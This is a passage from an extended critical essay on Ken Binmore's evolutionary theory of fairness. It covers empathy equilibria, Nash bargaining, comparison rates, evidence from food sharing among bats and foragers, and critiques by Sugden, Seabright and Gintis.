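4. If player 1 seems to have done better than player 2, onlookers who are open to influence are more likely to pick up M than N.

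N can resist variants only if it is a best reply to itself. Binmore turns this into a question for each player: if you could make everyone believe you had whatever empathetic preferences you claimed, would a false claim benefit you in the original position, judged by your real preferences? If both players answer no, their preferences form an empathy equilibrium. If both also have the same preferences, the equilibrium is symmetric.

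In the evolutionary story, the person who carries M sincerely holds the new preferences and his partner knows it, so nobody is deceived. The question about lying is still useful because onlookers judge his success by N, just as a liar who really held N would judge his own.

### Why the Nash solution comes back

Binmore's main result is that, at a symmetric empathy equilibrium, Adam and Eve get exactly what they would get by bargaining face to face. This holds whether or not an outside power enforces the agreement. He writes that social evolution will eventually "leach out all moral content from the device of the original position."

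*Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls* leaves out the proof and refers readers to *Just Playing*. We can reconstruct a proof from the model in the previous section, assuming a smooth frontier that gets steeper as Adam gains more.

We begin with enforcement. Let Adam and Eve gain *a* and *e* under the contract for the actual assignment, *C*, and *a*′ and *e*′ under the contract for the swapped assignment, *D*. Player 1 claims that one of Adam's utils is worth *r*<sub>1</sub> of Eve's, and player 2 claims that it is worth *r*<sub>2</sub>. Player 1 will be Adam under *C* and Eve under *D*, so the Nash solution makes this product as large as possible:

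(*r*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *e*′)(*e* + *r*<sub>2</sub>*a*′).

The first bracket is player 1's claimed gain and the second is player 2's, both in Eve's utils. We can leave out the probabilities of one half, which only rescale the product. The constants 1 − *V* drop out because we are measuring gains from the state of nature. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

steepness of the frontier at *C* = *r*<sub>1</sub>*q*

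steepness of the frontier at *D* = *r*<sub>2</sub>/*q*,

where *q* is player 2's gain divided by player 1's. If both players honestly claim the same rate, *r*, their gains are equal and *q* is 1. Both contracts are then the weighted utilitarian solution, where the steepness is *r*.

Now suppose player 1 exaggerates his rate by 1 percent. His true gain is still given by *ra* + *e*′. The lie moves both contracts along the frontier, where Eve loses about *r* utils for each util Adam gains. Player 1 therefore benefits only if Adam's gain rises by more under *C*, where player 1 is Adam, than under *D*, where he is Eve.

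The lie raises *r*<sub>1</sub> by 1 percent, which moves *C* in Adam's favor. But it also makes player 1 look better off than he is, which shifts the bargain toward player 2. If a fraction *k* of player 1's gain comes from the chance of being Adam, his claimed gain rises by *k* percent and *q* falls by *k* percent. The steepness at *C* then rises by (1 − *k*) percent and the steepness at *D* by *k* percent.

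So player 1 gains from the lie if *k* is less than one half. If *k* is more than one half, player 1 can gain by claiming a lower rate instead. (Moving the contracts also changes *q*, which reduces the difference between the two shifts but never reverses it.) Small lies bring no gain only when *k* is exactly one half, which requires *ra* = *e*.

That is the egalitarian condition. The contract already satisfies the utilitarian condition, and on a smooth frontier only the Nash solution satisfies both.

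Larger lies don't help either. Suppose the frontier is *e* = 1 − *a*², for which the equilibrium rate is about 1.155. If player 1 is honest, he expects to gain 0.667, measured in Eve's utils. If he claims a rate of 2, he expects 0.617, while player 2's expected gain rises to 0.682. If he claims a rate of 0.5, he expects 0.610.

The proof is different without enforcement because the players must choose from the points that *Y* and *Z* share. Binmore also fixes *V* at 1 here, so they can disagree only about *U*. We can choose units so that Adam and Eve each gain 1 at the Nash solution, which makes the rate there 1 too.

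Suppose everyone really holds this rate, but player 1 claims a different *U*. In the swapped assignment he is Eve, so his claim about Adam doesn't affect *Z*, the set of values available there. The largest product in *Z* is at (1, 1). If player 1 exaggerates *U*, he stretches *Y*, the set for the actual assignment, in his own direction. *Y* still contains (1, 1), so the players still agree on it. He gets 1 as Eve, but as Adam he gets something he claims is worth 1 that is really worth less.

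If he understates *U*, he shrinks *Y*. The largest product in *Y* is then at (*U*, 1), which is also in *Z*, so he gets 1 as Adam and less than 1 as Eve. Overstating or understating *U* by any amount therefore makes him worse off.

At any other common rate, a player can gain by slightly misstating the rate. Suppose again that the frontier is *e* = 1 − *a*² and both players weight Adam's and Eve's utils equally. If both are honest, player 1 gains 0.618 in either role. If he claims that one of Adam's utils is worth 1.05 of Eve's, he gains 0.635 as Adam and 0.667 as Eve. A player gains by exaggerating *U* whenever the frontier is steeper than *U* at the egalitarian solution, and by understating it whenever the frontier is less steep.

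Binmore's test compares what a player gets by lying with what he would get by being honest, whereas the onlookers in his model compare player 1 with player 2. This mismatch doesn't undermine his argument. A spiteful variant could make both players worse off and still do better than its partner, but at the equilibrium rate a liar does no better than his partner in either version of the model, so onlookers would have no reason to copy him.

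### Short, medium and long run

Binmore borrows his three time scales from the economic theory of the firm. In the short run, people make decisions with all their preferences fixed. In the medium run, or social time, empathetic preferences evolve to an empathy equilibrium while personal preferences hardly change. In the long run, or biological time, personal preferences evolve as well.

His chapter concentrates on the first two. If personal preferences also changed, Adam's and Eve's utilities for each contract would change, which would alter the feasible set and the rate that people would eventually adopt.

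To see how the short and medium runs differ, suppose that many pairs of Adams and Eves face the frontier *x*<sub>E</sub> = 1 − *x*<sub>A</sub>², with a state of nature of (0, 0). The Nash solution gives Adam about 0.577 and Eve 0.667. Given enough time, *U*/*V* settles at 0.667 divided by 0.577, or 1.155. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions then give the same payoffs as the Nash solution.

Now an invention gives Adam half as many utils again for any given payoff to Eve, so the frontier becomes *x*<sub>E</sub> = 1 − *x*<sub>A</sub>²/2.25. At first people keep their old rate:

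| | *U*/*V* | Adam | Eve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the invention | 1.155 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Short run, with enforcement (utilitarian) | 1.155 | 1.299 | 0.250 |
| Short run, without enforcement (egalitarian) | 1.155 | 0.685 | 0.791 |
| Medium run, with or without enforcement | 0.770 | 0.866 | 0.667 |

With enforcement, Adam's weighted gain is now six times Eve's. A player behind the veil would therefore benefit from claiming Adam's utils count for less, so variants with lower rates spread. Lower rates also spread without enforcement, because the frontier at the egalitarian solution is less steep than 1.155. In both cases the rate falls to 0.770, and Adam and Eve get what they would have got by bargaining.

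In the medium run, Eve is back where she started. The invention multiplied Adam's opportunities by 1.5. Because the Nash solution does not depend on the scale used to measure his utility, it multiplies his gain by 1.5 and leaves hers unchanged. If they use the egalitarian solution, Eve benefits from the invention only until the comparison rate adjusts.

Binmore says the purpose of a fairness norm is to move people to a new efficient contract without damaging conflict. The egalitarian solution seems well suited to this. If the feasible set grows and the state of nature stays the same, both people end up better off, because their gains over the state of nature grow in the same proportion. The utilitarian solution fits much less well, since in the example it takes away more than half of what Eve had before the invention. She is still better off than in the state of nature, but it is hard to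 believe she would quietly accept such a loss unless someone forced her to.

*On the evolutionary origins of equity* credits the game theorist Ehud Kalai with showing that people who bargain in different situations will keep their gains in fixed proportions. Kalai thought it would be harder to work out what those proportions should be. Binmore uses the empathy equilibrium to answer this question. In the medium run, the proportions are those of the Nash solution to the problems people have faced so far.

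### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model assumes that all pairs face the same feasible set and the same state of nature until the rate has settled. Real couples share food one day and chores the next, and may use one rate for both. Suppose that half of all encounters have the old frontier from our example and half have the new one, that an outside power enforces every agreement, and that people use the same rate in both. Small lies then bring no gain, on average, when the rate is about 0.887.

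| | Adam and Eve under the fairness norm | Adam and Eve if they bargain directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old frontier | 0.444, 0.803 | 0.577, 0.667 |
| New frontier | 0.998, 0.557 | 0.866, 0.667 |

The comparison rate has stopped changing, but the fairness norm and bargaining power still give different results in every encounter. The norm favors Adam where his opportunities are good and Eve where they aren't. So Binmore's claim that the norm loses its moral content seems to hold only if people use a separate rate for each kind of problem, or if their problems are all alike. He expects rates to differ between contexts, but each context would have to recur often enough for its own rate to settle.

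A second assumption is that onlookers judge success by the rate they already hold. Suppose they instead used a fixed measure that counted one of Adam's utils the same as one of Eve's. With enforcement and the frontier *e* = 1 − *a*², the rate would then settle at about 1.076. Adam would get 0.538 and Eve 0.711, which is roughly halfway between the Nash solution and the choice of a utilitarian who weights them equally.

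Binmore also needs Adams and Eves to copy one another. He describes Adam as a representative man and Eve as a representative woman, but if men copied only men, they would judge a variant only by how it did for Adam. The earlier lie, in which player 1 claimed a rate of 2 when the equilibrium rate was 1.155, lowered his expected gain only because he lost so much as Eve. As Adam, he got 0.736 instead of 0.577. A variant like this could spread among men while variants with the opposite bias spread among women, and the two groups would end up with different rates.

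The version without enforcement is much more robust on both points, because a liar gains nothing in either role at its equilibrium rate. It therefore doesn't matter how onlookers weigh the two roles, or whether they copy only their own sex. Binmore thinks human fairness norms evolved without enforcement, so the more robust result applies to the case he cares about more. That result still depends on people being able to demand another toss and on fixing *V* at 1, both of which the previous section questioned.

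Both versions assume that players know each other's empathetic preferences, and the variant's success depends on this assumption. Player 1 gets a different deal than an ordinary player would only because player 2 can tell that his preferences are unusual and bargains accordingly. If she took him for an ordinary player, she would have no reason to offer him different terms. The pressure on the common rate would then weaken or disappear, and a society might keep whatever rate it happened to have.

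People who deal with each other every day can probably guess one another's standards fairly well. Strangers are less likely to be able to, and Binmore's theory relies on cultural evolution mainly to explain how people deal with strangers.

### Will a population settle on one bargain?

Binmore assumes that players who adjust their strategies reach the Nash bargaining solution. A game he discussed in his 1988 paper offers some support for this assumption. In this game, Adam and Eve each demand an amount at the same moment, without consulting each other. If the two demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing.

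Every efficient division in which both gain is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If Eve demands 40 percent of a cake, Adam can do no better than demand 60, and the same reasoning applies to 90 and 10. But if the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, Adam will raise his demand until asking for 1 percent more makes agreement about 1 percent less likely. Eve will do the same.

At that point, a 1 percent increase in Adam's demand is as risky as a 1 percent increase in Eve's. They could therefore keep the risk the same by raising his demand by 1 percent and lowering hers by 1 percent. Since the lines of equal risk run close to the frontier, the frontier's steepness at that point must be about *e*/*a*. This is the condition for the Nash solution, so a little uncertainty is enough to select one of the infinitely many equilibria.

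This argument is about individual players at an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that a population will get there. In a chapter that follows Binmore's in the same volume, Skyrms considers people who repeatedly play the demand game with a cake and no veil of ignorance. Suppose half of them are greedy and always claim two-thirds of the cake, while the other half are modest and always claim one-third. A greedy player gets two-thirds when she meets a modest one and nothing when she meets another greedy one, so she averages one-third, which is what modest players always get. If greedy players become more common, they do worse than modest ones and their numbers fall again. The mixture is stable, although a quarter of all meetings end with neither player getting any cake.

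Binmore's test doesn't rule out mixtures of this kind, since it checks only whether a population that already shares one set of preferences can resist a variant. Evolutionary stability has two standard conditions. The first is that the normal type must be a best reply to itself. The second is that if a variant does exactly as well as the normal type against the normal type, it must do worse than the normal type against the variant.

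The calculations above suggest that, whether the common rate is too low or too high, rates slightly closer to the Nash rate do better. A society whose members already hold similar preferences could therefore approach the Nash rate in small steps. This does not explain how their preferences became similar.

### Copying winners

Binmore's mechanism also requires people to copy those who get more. In his 2006 article, Binmore wrote that people imitate neighbors whom they see as winners. In his British Academy lecture, he wrote that people pick up social indices from those they "admire or respect." The people they admire are not always the ones who get more. If a village admires a woman who regularly takes less than she could get, her way of comparing people might spread even though it doesn't benefit her, and the common rate could differ from the one that would evolve if people copied only winners.

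In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), the economist Herbert Gintis rejects the connection between morality and bargaining power. He argues that moral rules are not solutions to the Nash bargaining problem, because evolution has given people emotions that make them embrace altruistic and group-minded ideals. Binmore could reply that his theory allows Adam to care about Eve, since her welfare can enter his personal preferences. But this reply doesn't cover emotions that affect whom people copy. A society that enjoyed watching modest people succeed would put different pressures on the comparison rate than a society that admired hard bargainers.

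*On the evolutionary origins of equity* explains the proportions of a fair split differently. In its model, individuals choose whom to cooperate with, as buyers and sellers do in a market, and the proportions depend on what each partner could get elsewhere.

The two accounts make different predictions. In Binmore's model, as in the Meeting Game, what Adam could get by leaving Eve for good matters only if it is better than the bargain. If people can change partners easily, their alternatives will often be nearly as good as the bargain, and the market account seems more realistic. Binmore's model fits better where people can't easily leave each other, as is often true of members of a household.

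### What does fairness add to bargaining power?

Binmore argues that fairness matters in the short run, even if it eventually gives people what they could have got by bargaining. He himself asks what use a norm is if it only hides "the iron fist in a velvet glove." He answers that new opportunities keep appearing, and people need to agree quickly on how to share them. If they had to fight over each one, or wait for evolution to find a new equilibrium, they would lose much of the benefit.

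Fairness can be useful even after the rate has settled. As Ślepowroński explains Binmore's view, people don't have time to bargain over everything, so they go straight to the deal that bargaining would have produced. This saves time and prevents quarrels, but it doesn't protect the weaker party. What that means for the moral authority of fairness norms is a separate question.

Binmore thinks the short run seems unimportant only to people who look at hard cases, as the philosophers he criticizes do. He compares studying hard cases to watching a young jackdaw observed by the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. The bird had never taken a bath, but when someone put it on a marble-topped table, it went through all the motions of bathing. Lorenz learned a good deal from this about which parts of bathing are instinctive, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that jackdaws evolved to bathe on marble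 tables. Similarly, Binmore thinks hard cases can reveal how our sense of fairness works, even though it did not evolve to handle them.

This answer is in some tension with Binmore's own result. He thinks fairness works best on small problems, but these come up so often that their comparison rates have had time to settle. If a separate rate applies to the washing up, fairness should by now give each person roughly what they could get by bargaining. Fair outcomes should differ most from bargained ones when a problem is new, but Binmore is least confident that fairness works on large new problems.

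His best reply may be that even routine problems are never quite the same twice. One evening Eve has a cold, and the next there are guests and twice as many plates. As in the example with two frontiers, if people use one rate for all these evenings, it can't match their bargaining power on each one. The share that seems fair on a given evening will then differ somewhat from what Adam or Eve could have got by holding out.

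## The evolutionary history Binmore proposes for fairness

Comparison rates are useful only to people who can imagine being someone else and work out what they would agree to in that position. Binmore therefore has to explain how this ability evolved. He requires every step to be a small change to something that already existed, and he rules out "hopeful monsters", biologists' term for animals greatly improved by a single mutation.

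Binmore put a question mark after the title of the diagram that summarizes this history in his lecture, and the steps do differ a good deal in how well evidence supports them:

| Proposed step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Animals share food to insure each other against hunger | Observations and experiments, especially on vampire bats |
| Our ancestors evolved a way to settle shares before knowing who would be lucky | Conjecture |
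| Relatives weigh each other's interests by how closely they are related | Established biological theory, though its role in fairness is conjecture |
| People extend this treatment to strangers, as honorary relatives | Conjecture |
| Culture sets the comparison rates for strangers | Indirect evidence from differences between societies |

### Food sharing as insurance

A vampire bat that doesn't feed for about sixty hours is likely to die, and its hunts sometimes fail. In 1984 the biologist Gerald Wilkinson reported that hungry bats beg from roostmates, which sometimes regurgitate blood for them. Even unrelated bats share blood, and a bat is much more likely to feed one that has fed it before. Binmore concludes that the bats are in effect insuring each other. The arrangement needs no outside enforcement, because a bat that refuses to help risks getting no help later.

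Later research supports Wilkinson's account. *Reciprocity*, a review of exchange among animals, describes experiments that extended his findings. Researchers removed a bat from a captive colony, kept it without food for a day, and recorded which bats fed it when it returned. *Principles of cooperation across systems* adds that the bats in the most desperate need were the most likely to receive blood, as we would expect if sharing blood works as insurance. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, found that cooperative relationships also affect which bats meet while foraging.

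But the bats may be unusual. *Game theory in biology* notes that biologists still disagree about whether other animals reciprocate at all, and cites a review that found that firm evidence is rare. The bats show that evolution can produce insurance between unrelated animals, but not that our own ancestors had it.

Binmore next imagines a time before people hunted together, when Adam and Eve foraged separately. Suppose that on some days only one of them finds food, with equal chances for each, and brings home 10 units. Suppose also that *x* units are worth √*x* utils to either of them. Without a pact, each can expect half of √10, or about 1.58 utils, on such a day. If they agree to share equally, each gets √5, or about 2.24 utils.

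Repetition can enforce this pact. By sharing, the lucky one gives up 0.93 utils today and gains 0.65 on average on each later day of this kind. If a refusal would end the sharing for good, sharing is worthwhile as long as the chance of another such day is at least 59 percent.

Adam and Eve don't need a comparison rate here, because each compares only his or her own possible futures and both want the same equal split. Binmore calls their situation a veil of uncertainty. He thinks that if evolution equipped people to solve this problem, it also gave them much of what they need to use the original position. They only have to replace one of their possible future selves with another person. He points out that people already want different things when tired and hungry than when comfortable and well fed.

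However, the equal split depends on Adam and Eve being equally likely to be lucky. Suppose Eve is the better forager and is the lucky one on three out of four such days. She would then want the unlucky one to get only 1 unit, while Adam would want the unlucky one to get 9. Once they differ in a lasting way like this, they have to bargain.

Lasting differences also affect enforcement. Binmore says that animals who interact repeatedly can achieve whatever a legally binding insurance contract could. If our sense of fairness had inherited this feature, it might produce the utilitarian outcome that he associates with enforced bargains. But an unlucky forager will be lucky on another day, while Adam never takes Eve's place, so a contract that gives him 0.5 and her 11.75 won't even out over time. This gives Adam a reason to resist the contract, but it doesn't explain how he could make Eve accept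 one that is better for him.

As far as anyone knows, the bats also insure each other without imagining each other's situations. So the need for insurance doesn't by itself explain why humans would have evolved a more elaborate method.

### Relatives and honorary relatives

Binmore takes the first comparison rates from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Hamilton's rule implies that evolution should lead animals to care about relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. Suppose Adam carries a rare gene, and Eve is his full cousin. There is a one-half chance that he got the gene from the parent through whom they are related, a one-half chance that this parent's sibling also carries it, and a one-half chance that the sibling passed it on to Eve. Multiplying these gives a one-eighth chance that Eve carries the gene too, so Adam should count a unit of Eve's fitness (her success in passing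 on genes) as worth one-eighth of a unit of his own.

This gives Adam a rate, but Eve doesn't share it. One unit of his fitness is worth eight units of hers by his rate and one-eighth of a unit by her rate, so the two rates differ by a factor of 64. Hamilton's rule alone doesn't lead the cousins to agree, though a family could perhaps take its standard from older relatives, since a grandmother equally related to both cousins would weight them equally. Hamilton's rule also describes sympathy, which belongs in personal preferences, and Binmore's account still requires people to turn that sympathy into empathetic preferences.

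To explain the move from relatives to strangers, Binmore borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an expanding circle of moral concern. He guesses that the circle sometimes expands by mistake. For example, Adam might misread a situation and treat Eve as a sister, or behave in a single encounter as if he would meet her again. Such mistakes usually leave him worse off, and evolution eliminates them. Occasionally, though, the mistaken behavior can survive because it is also an equilibrium of the game he is actually playing. Binmore thinks people first treated outsiders as honorary relatives when they joined the clan through marriage or adoption. He asks what other model people could have followed if they dealt regularly only with kin.

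Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, assumes that everyone in an ancestral band was related in some way. Recent foragers don't fit this description well. *The Relative Importance of "Cooperative Context" and Kinship in Structuring Cooperative Behavior* cites a study of 32 forager societies in which primary kin generally made up less than 10 percent of a band. Some of the other members may have been more distant relatives, but a substantial number were unrelated. In Agta and BaYaka camps, individuals had one to four unrelated friends with whom they spent as much time as with close kin.

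*Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (Crittenden and Zes, 2015) found that children may favor kin when they share food, but that most pairs who shared did so in both directions, whether or not they were related. If ancestral bands were similar, people could also have modeled their dealings with strangers on friendships based on exchange. That would seem to make it less necessary for Binmore to suppose that they first treated strangers as honorary relatives. It would also leave him without a biological starting point for the rates at which people compare utility, since friends have no fixed degree of relationship.

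### One structure, many rates

Binmore thinks culture has to supply the comparison rates for strangers. He thinks that, as with language, children inherit the structure (the original position) and learn the local rates, which can differ between contexts and change over time. In his view, this explains why people in different places consider such different divisions fair, a variation the political theorist Jon Elster documented in *Local Justice* (1992).

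This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Any efficient division from which both people gain is the egalitarian solution if we set the comparison rate *U*/*V* equal to Eve's gain divided by Adam's. If we can choose a new rate for each society and context, no single division can count against the claim that everyone uses the same structure.

Binmore expects need, ability, effort and social status each to affect what people consider fair in the same direction in every well-established society, though the size of the effect will vary. For instance, his theory suggests that people will always consider it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share than someone of low status.

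One of Binmore's own examples seems to point the other way. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, he describes how a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table would get into trouble for taking too much of his favorite dish. We might reconcile the two if something other than low status, such as having nowhere else to dine, reduced this man's fair share. But such an explanation is useful only if we can settle on it before we know who got what.

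### Sharing without bosses

Binmore's evidence for a universal structure of fairness comes mainly from hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, because our ancestors' social contracts left no fossils. He reports that anthropologists found similar arrangements in the Kalahari, Greenland, Australia, Paraguay and Siberia, where these peoples tolerated no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. He infers that the structure of fairness is part of the human genome.

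Binmore says that murder and infanticide were common in these societies, and that people hoarded food when they thought they could get away with it. In some, Eve might grab food from Adam if she thought he had more than his fair share, and Adam could do nothing about it if the rest of the group agreed with her. Anthropologists call this tolerated stealing.

This detail suggests that equal sharing may depend on the rest of the band, which Binmore's two-person model leaves out. A skilled hunter bargaining with one other person might expect a large share, but he can't if everyone else in the band is ready to take his meat. In that case, the band shares equally because the majority can overpower any individual, and we don't need a veil of ignorance to explain it.

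Binmore also restricts his evidence to societies that live entirely by foraging, because he thinks social contracts evolve along with economies. This weakens his inference about genes. If how people get food shapes how they share it, foragers on different continents might share alike simply because they face similar problems. *Binmore's Humeanism* (2006) criticizes him more generally for drawing far-reaching conclusions about human nature from limited evidence about the past.

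Seabright adds that societies can share material goods equally and still be fairly hierarchical in status. He also finds it unclear why, if equality is so deeply rooted, most farming societies before the industrial age held very unequal ideas of justice. Binmore could reply that only the structure is universal. But then equal sharing among foragers is evidence about their comparison rates and bargaining positions as much as about that structure.

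More recent work on foragers supports the idea of sharing as insurance, with some qualifications. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* describes food sharing as essential to survival because hunting is uncertain. Research cited in *The Relative Importance of "Cooperative Context" and Kinship in Structuring Cooperative Behavior* found that when a Hiwi family in South America gave another family a kilogram of food, it later got back most of that amount, with 0.69 kilograms in meat and 0.08 kilograms in other food.

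*Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation* presents a model in which trying to reduce variation in the food supply produces high reciprocity only among hunters. This suggests that hunters may first share with each other to reduce risk, and that concern for people's welfare may then play some part in how food reaches everyone else. Insurance would explain sharing among hunters better than sharing with everyone else, because someone who never hunts can't repay meat with meat.

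How people got their food may also matter. In *The Psychology of Justice*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) offer Binmore what they call a friendly amendment. They argue that moral judgments depend on process as much as on outcome. In judging a killing, for example, people consider who did it, how and why, as well as the death itself. A theory based only on gains over the state of nature would treat a hunter who tracked an animal for two days the same as one who stole the carcass, if their payoffs were the same. Binmore could include some of this through effort, which he expects to affect what people consider fair, but effort doesn't distinguish hunting from stealing when both take the same amount of work.

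### Could simple conventions be enough?

Sugden's drivers, who give way to whoever reached the crossroads first, need much less than Binmore's history provides. Sugden's idea that such rules spread by analogy from one situation to another resembles Binmore's account of the expanding circle, in which people apply a rule to a game it did not evolve for. A rule as simple as "first come, first served" could spread in the same way.

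In his reply to Sugden, Binmore says that Skyrms, who commented in one of the 2006 symposia on *Natural Justice*, also sees nothing special about fairness norms. Skyrms's model of people demanding shares of a cake doesn't need a veil of ignorance.

Binmore says that a Nash equilibrium has both a rational and an evolutionary interpretation. In his lecture, he illustrates the evolutionary interpretation with songbirds, which sing in spring to claim territory and avoid unnecessary fights. They behave as if they had worked out a good strategy, though they understand nothing about it.

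In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore claims only that evolution produces the outcome people would have reached by bargaining behind a veil, not that they must imagine doing so. This is a good answer to the complaint that drivers don't perform such calculations. But it also makes the original position less necessary, because something else must now steer people toward that outcome. The two interpretations of Nash equilibrium can't do this, since almost every convention Sugden might propose is also a Nash equilibrium. Binmore accepts that his method is speculative.

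### Would a sense of fairness have paid?

Seabright asks what advantage a sense of fairness could have given our ancestors. Binmore thinks they were mostly self-interested, apart from caring for kin, and cooperated because others would punish them if they didn't. This required them to watch each other closely. But people who met so often could have settled their shares by ordinary bargaining. Anyone who considered the view from behind a veil of ignorance would have done worse than rivals who pressed their advantage.

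If people instead couldn't watch each other so closely, fairness might have helped them coordinate when they had no chance to bargain, but cheating would have been easy. Seabright imagines a forager who finds honey while alone in the forest, eats some and hides the rest. He thinks such cheating must have happened often enough to undermine cooperation among purely self-interested people.

Seabright's solution is to accept that people evolved some concern for others, and he concentrates on reciprocity, by which he means a tendency to repay kindness and punish cheating even when it isn't in one's own interest. People would rather deal with someone who has this tendency, so having it can be an advantage if others can recognize it. He cites a theory that laughter evolved as a sign of goodwill because, unlike a smile, it is very hard to fake. He also suggests how reciprocity could develop into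 a sense of justice. If you fed me when I was hungry, my help will be worth most to you when you are hungry, so I have to learn to imagine your situation.

Binmore accepts that bargaining could serve the same purpose as fairness, and says it often does in modern commerce. But he thinks fairness evolved before language, when nobody could negotiate in the modern sense. Seabright had considered a similar possibility, that people in ancestral bands could watch each other well enough to punish cheats but not well enough to bargain. He thought it unlikely, because people need to meet only occasionally to agree on rules. Binmore's point about language is a reasonable answer, since people without language could still have watched each other.

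This answer is incomplete, because his songbirds settle competing claims without language or fairness, and we still need to know why our ancestors couldn't rely on displays and threats. A band without language would also lack some of the easy punishments he describes among modern foragers, such as refusing to speak to offenders.

Binmore and Seabright are closer on concern for others than they first appear. Binmore thinks most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, and traces this to the care for kin that Hamilton's rule predicts. He doubts that people can reliably signal good character, because newspapers report so much successful deceit. Seabright argues that even a little genuine reciprocity can have a large effect, because selfish people will imitate it to earn a good reputation. Binmore uses the same idea in a model of a labor market, where one player in eight is a committed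 reciprocator and the selfish players imitate them until the last few rounds.

### Policing the equilibrium

Gintis objects to the folk theorem itself, arguing that its equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. Part of the problem arises even with two players. In a population that plays the grim strategy, someone who always plays dove does just as well as everyone else, because nobody ever cheats. Such people can therefore become more common by chance, and once there are enough of them, people gain by cheating. Gintis thinks cooperation depends instead on strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward and punish regardless of self-interest.

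Binmore replies that, for much the same reason, Gintis's standard would rule out every pure strategy (one that doesn't randomize) in an indefinitely repeated game. He thinks an evolving population can instead drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. This seems a fair objection to demanding perfect stability, but drift is still a danger. Cooperation is safer if cheating happens occasionally and those who punish it do better than those who don't.

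They also disagree about how difficult policing is. As Seabright reports, Gintis argues that cooperation breaks down if retaliation is even slightly unreliable. Binmore answers that monitoring takes almost no effort in a small community, and says that neighbors in his own village enjoyed keeping track of him. People who fail to shun an offender also risk being treated as outsiders.

However, villages are more settled than many forager camps. Foragers often move and change companions, and *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* links how they cooperate to how stable their camps are. Binmore's conditions probably held much better in some ancestral camps than in others.

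Ross (2006), in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, defends Binmore against both critics. According to Binmore, Ross argues that strong reciprocity would itself require a hopeful monster, because Gintis's account involves sudden changes in human evolution. Binmore suggests that Gintis could avoid this by proposing that ordinary self-interested reciprocity evolved first and strong reciprocity developed from it, which would make the folk theorem part of Gintis's account.

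Binmore says that if Gintis and Seabright are right, he would have to rewrite substantial parts of *Natural Justice*, but its essential message would survive. His claim that fairness helps people choose among equilibria could plausibly survive. His claim that comparison rates come to reflect bargaining power is more vulnerable, because it depends on people taking whatever advantages they can get.

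## Evidence from experiments and evolutionary models

Binmore's theory of fairness makes four claims about how people behave, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

- People share gains in proportion to what they think each person is worth.
- They work out these shares as if they were bargaining behind a veil of ignorance.
- Their comparison rates drift until fair shares match the Nash bargaining solution.
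- In every society, the rates respond in the same direction to need, ability, effort and social status.

Psychologists have tested proportional sharing many times. There is less evidence on the other claims, and much of it comes from studies with other aims.

### Proportional sharing

Aristotle held that what is just is what is proportional. In the 1960s, social psychologists turned this idea into equity theory, which predicts that Adam and Eve will consider their gains, *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>E</sub>, fair when

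*g*<sub>A</sub>/*w*<sub>A</sub> = *g*<sub>E</sub>/*w*<sub>E</sub>,

where *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>E</sub> measure how worthy each of them is. Suppose that only hours of work count, and that Adam works ten hours and Eve five for a joint payment of $60. He should then get $40 and she should get $20. If they get $30 each, both should feel uncomfortable, and either of them can restore the proportion, Adam by working less or Eve by working more.

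People do behave roughly like this. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* reviews research which found that people are distressed when they get more or less than they deserve, especially when they get less, and adjust how much they contribute in response. In economic games, they divide what they have produced together according to the talent, effort and resources that each put in. Some give up their own money to make a distribution more proportional. Researchers have found similar patterns in many societies, including hunter-gatherer societies, and in young children.

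Equity theory's formula is also the formula for the egalitarian solution, with worth in place of the social index, so Binmore concludes that modern fairness norms are egalitarian rather than utilitarian. But a utilitarian could also divide money proportionally. Suppose every doubling of a person's money adds the same number of utils, so that utility is the logarithm of money. A utilitarian dividing *M* dollars would choose Adam's share, *x*, to maximize *U* ln *x* + *V* ln(*M* − *x*), which gives *x*/(*M* − *x*) = *U*/*V*. This division is proportional to the weights rather than to their reciprocals. To tell the two rules apart, experimenters would need to know people's utility functions as well as their contributions and rewards.

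Equity theory also does not specify what makes someone worthy or what starting point we should measure gains from. Psychologists say the answers depend on context. Binmore thinks research stalled because nobody had a theory of how worth should vary with context, and he offers one.

### Need, ability, effort and status

Once comparison rates have settled, Adam's index divided by Eve's equals his gain divided by hers at the Nash solution. So we can predict how something affects his index by working out how it affects the bargain, as Binmore does in chapter 11 of *Natural Justice*. In Le Pargneux's summary of the results, a person's index rises with need and ability and falls with effort and status, but status also raises what the person gets if there is no agreement.

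A small example reproduces all four directions. Adam and Eve are dividing a sum of money and get nothing if they disagree. A fraction *y* of the money is worth √*y* utils to either of them. We then change one thing about Adam at a time and find the new Nash solution:

| Change to Adam | His share of the money | His gain in utils | Eve's gain in utils | His index divided by hers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
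| None | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Need: he becomes willing to gamble at fair odds, so his utility is *y* | 67% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Ability: he gets half as many utils again from any amount | 50% | 1.06 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| Effort: his part of the work costs him 0.2 utils | 58% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Status: he gets 0.2 utils even without an agreement | 58% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Adam gets more money when he has to work harder, so the row for effort is consistent with equity theory, in which working harder makes a person worthier. His index falls because it applies to his gain after we subtract the cost of the work, while equity theorists usually look at the payment itself.

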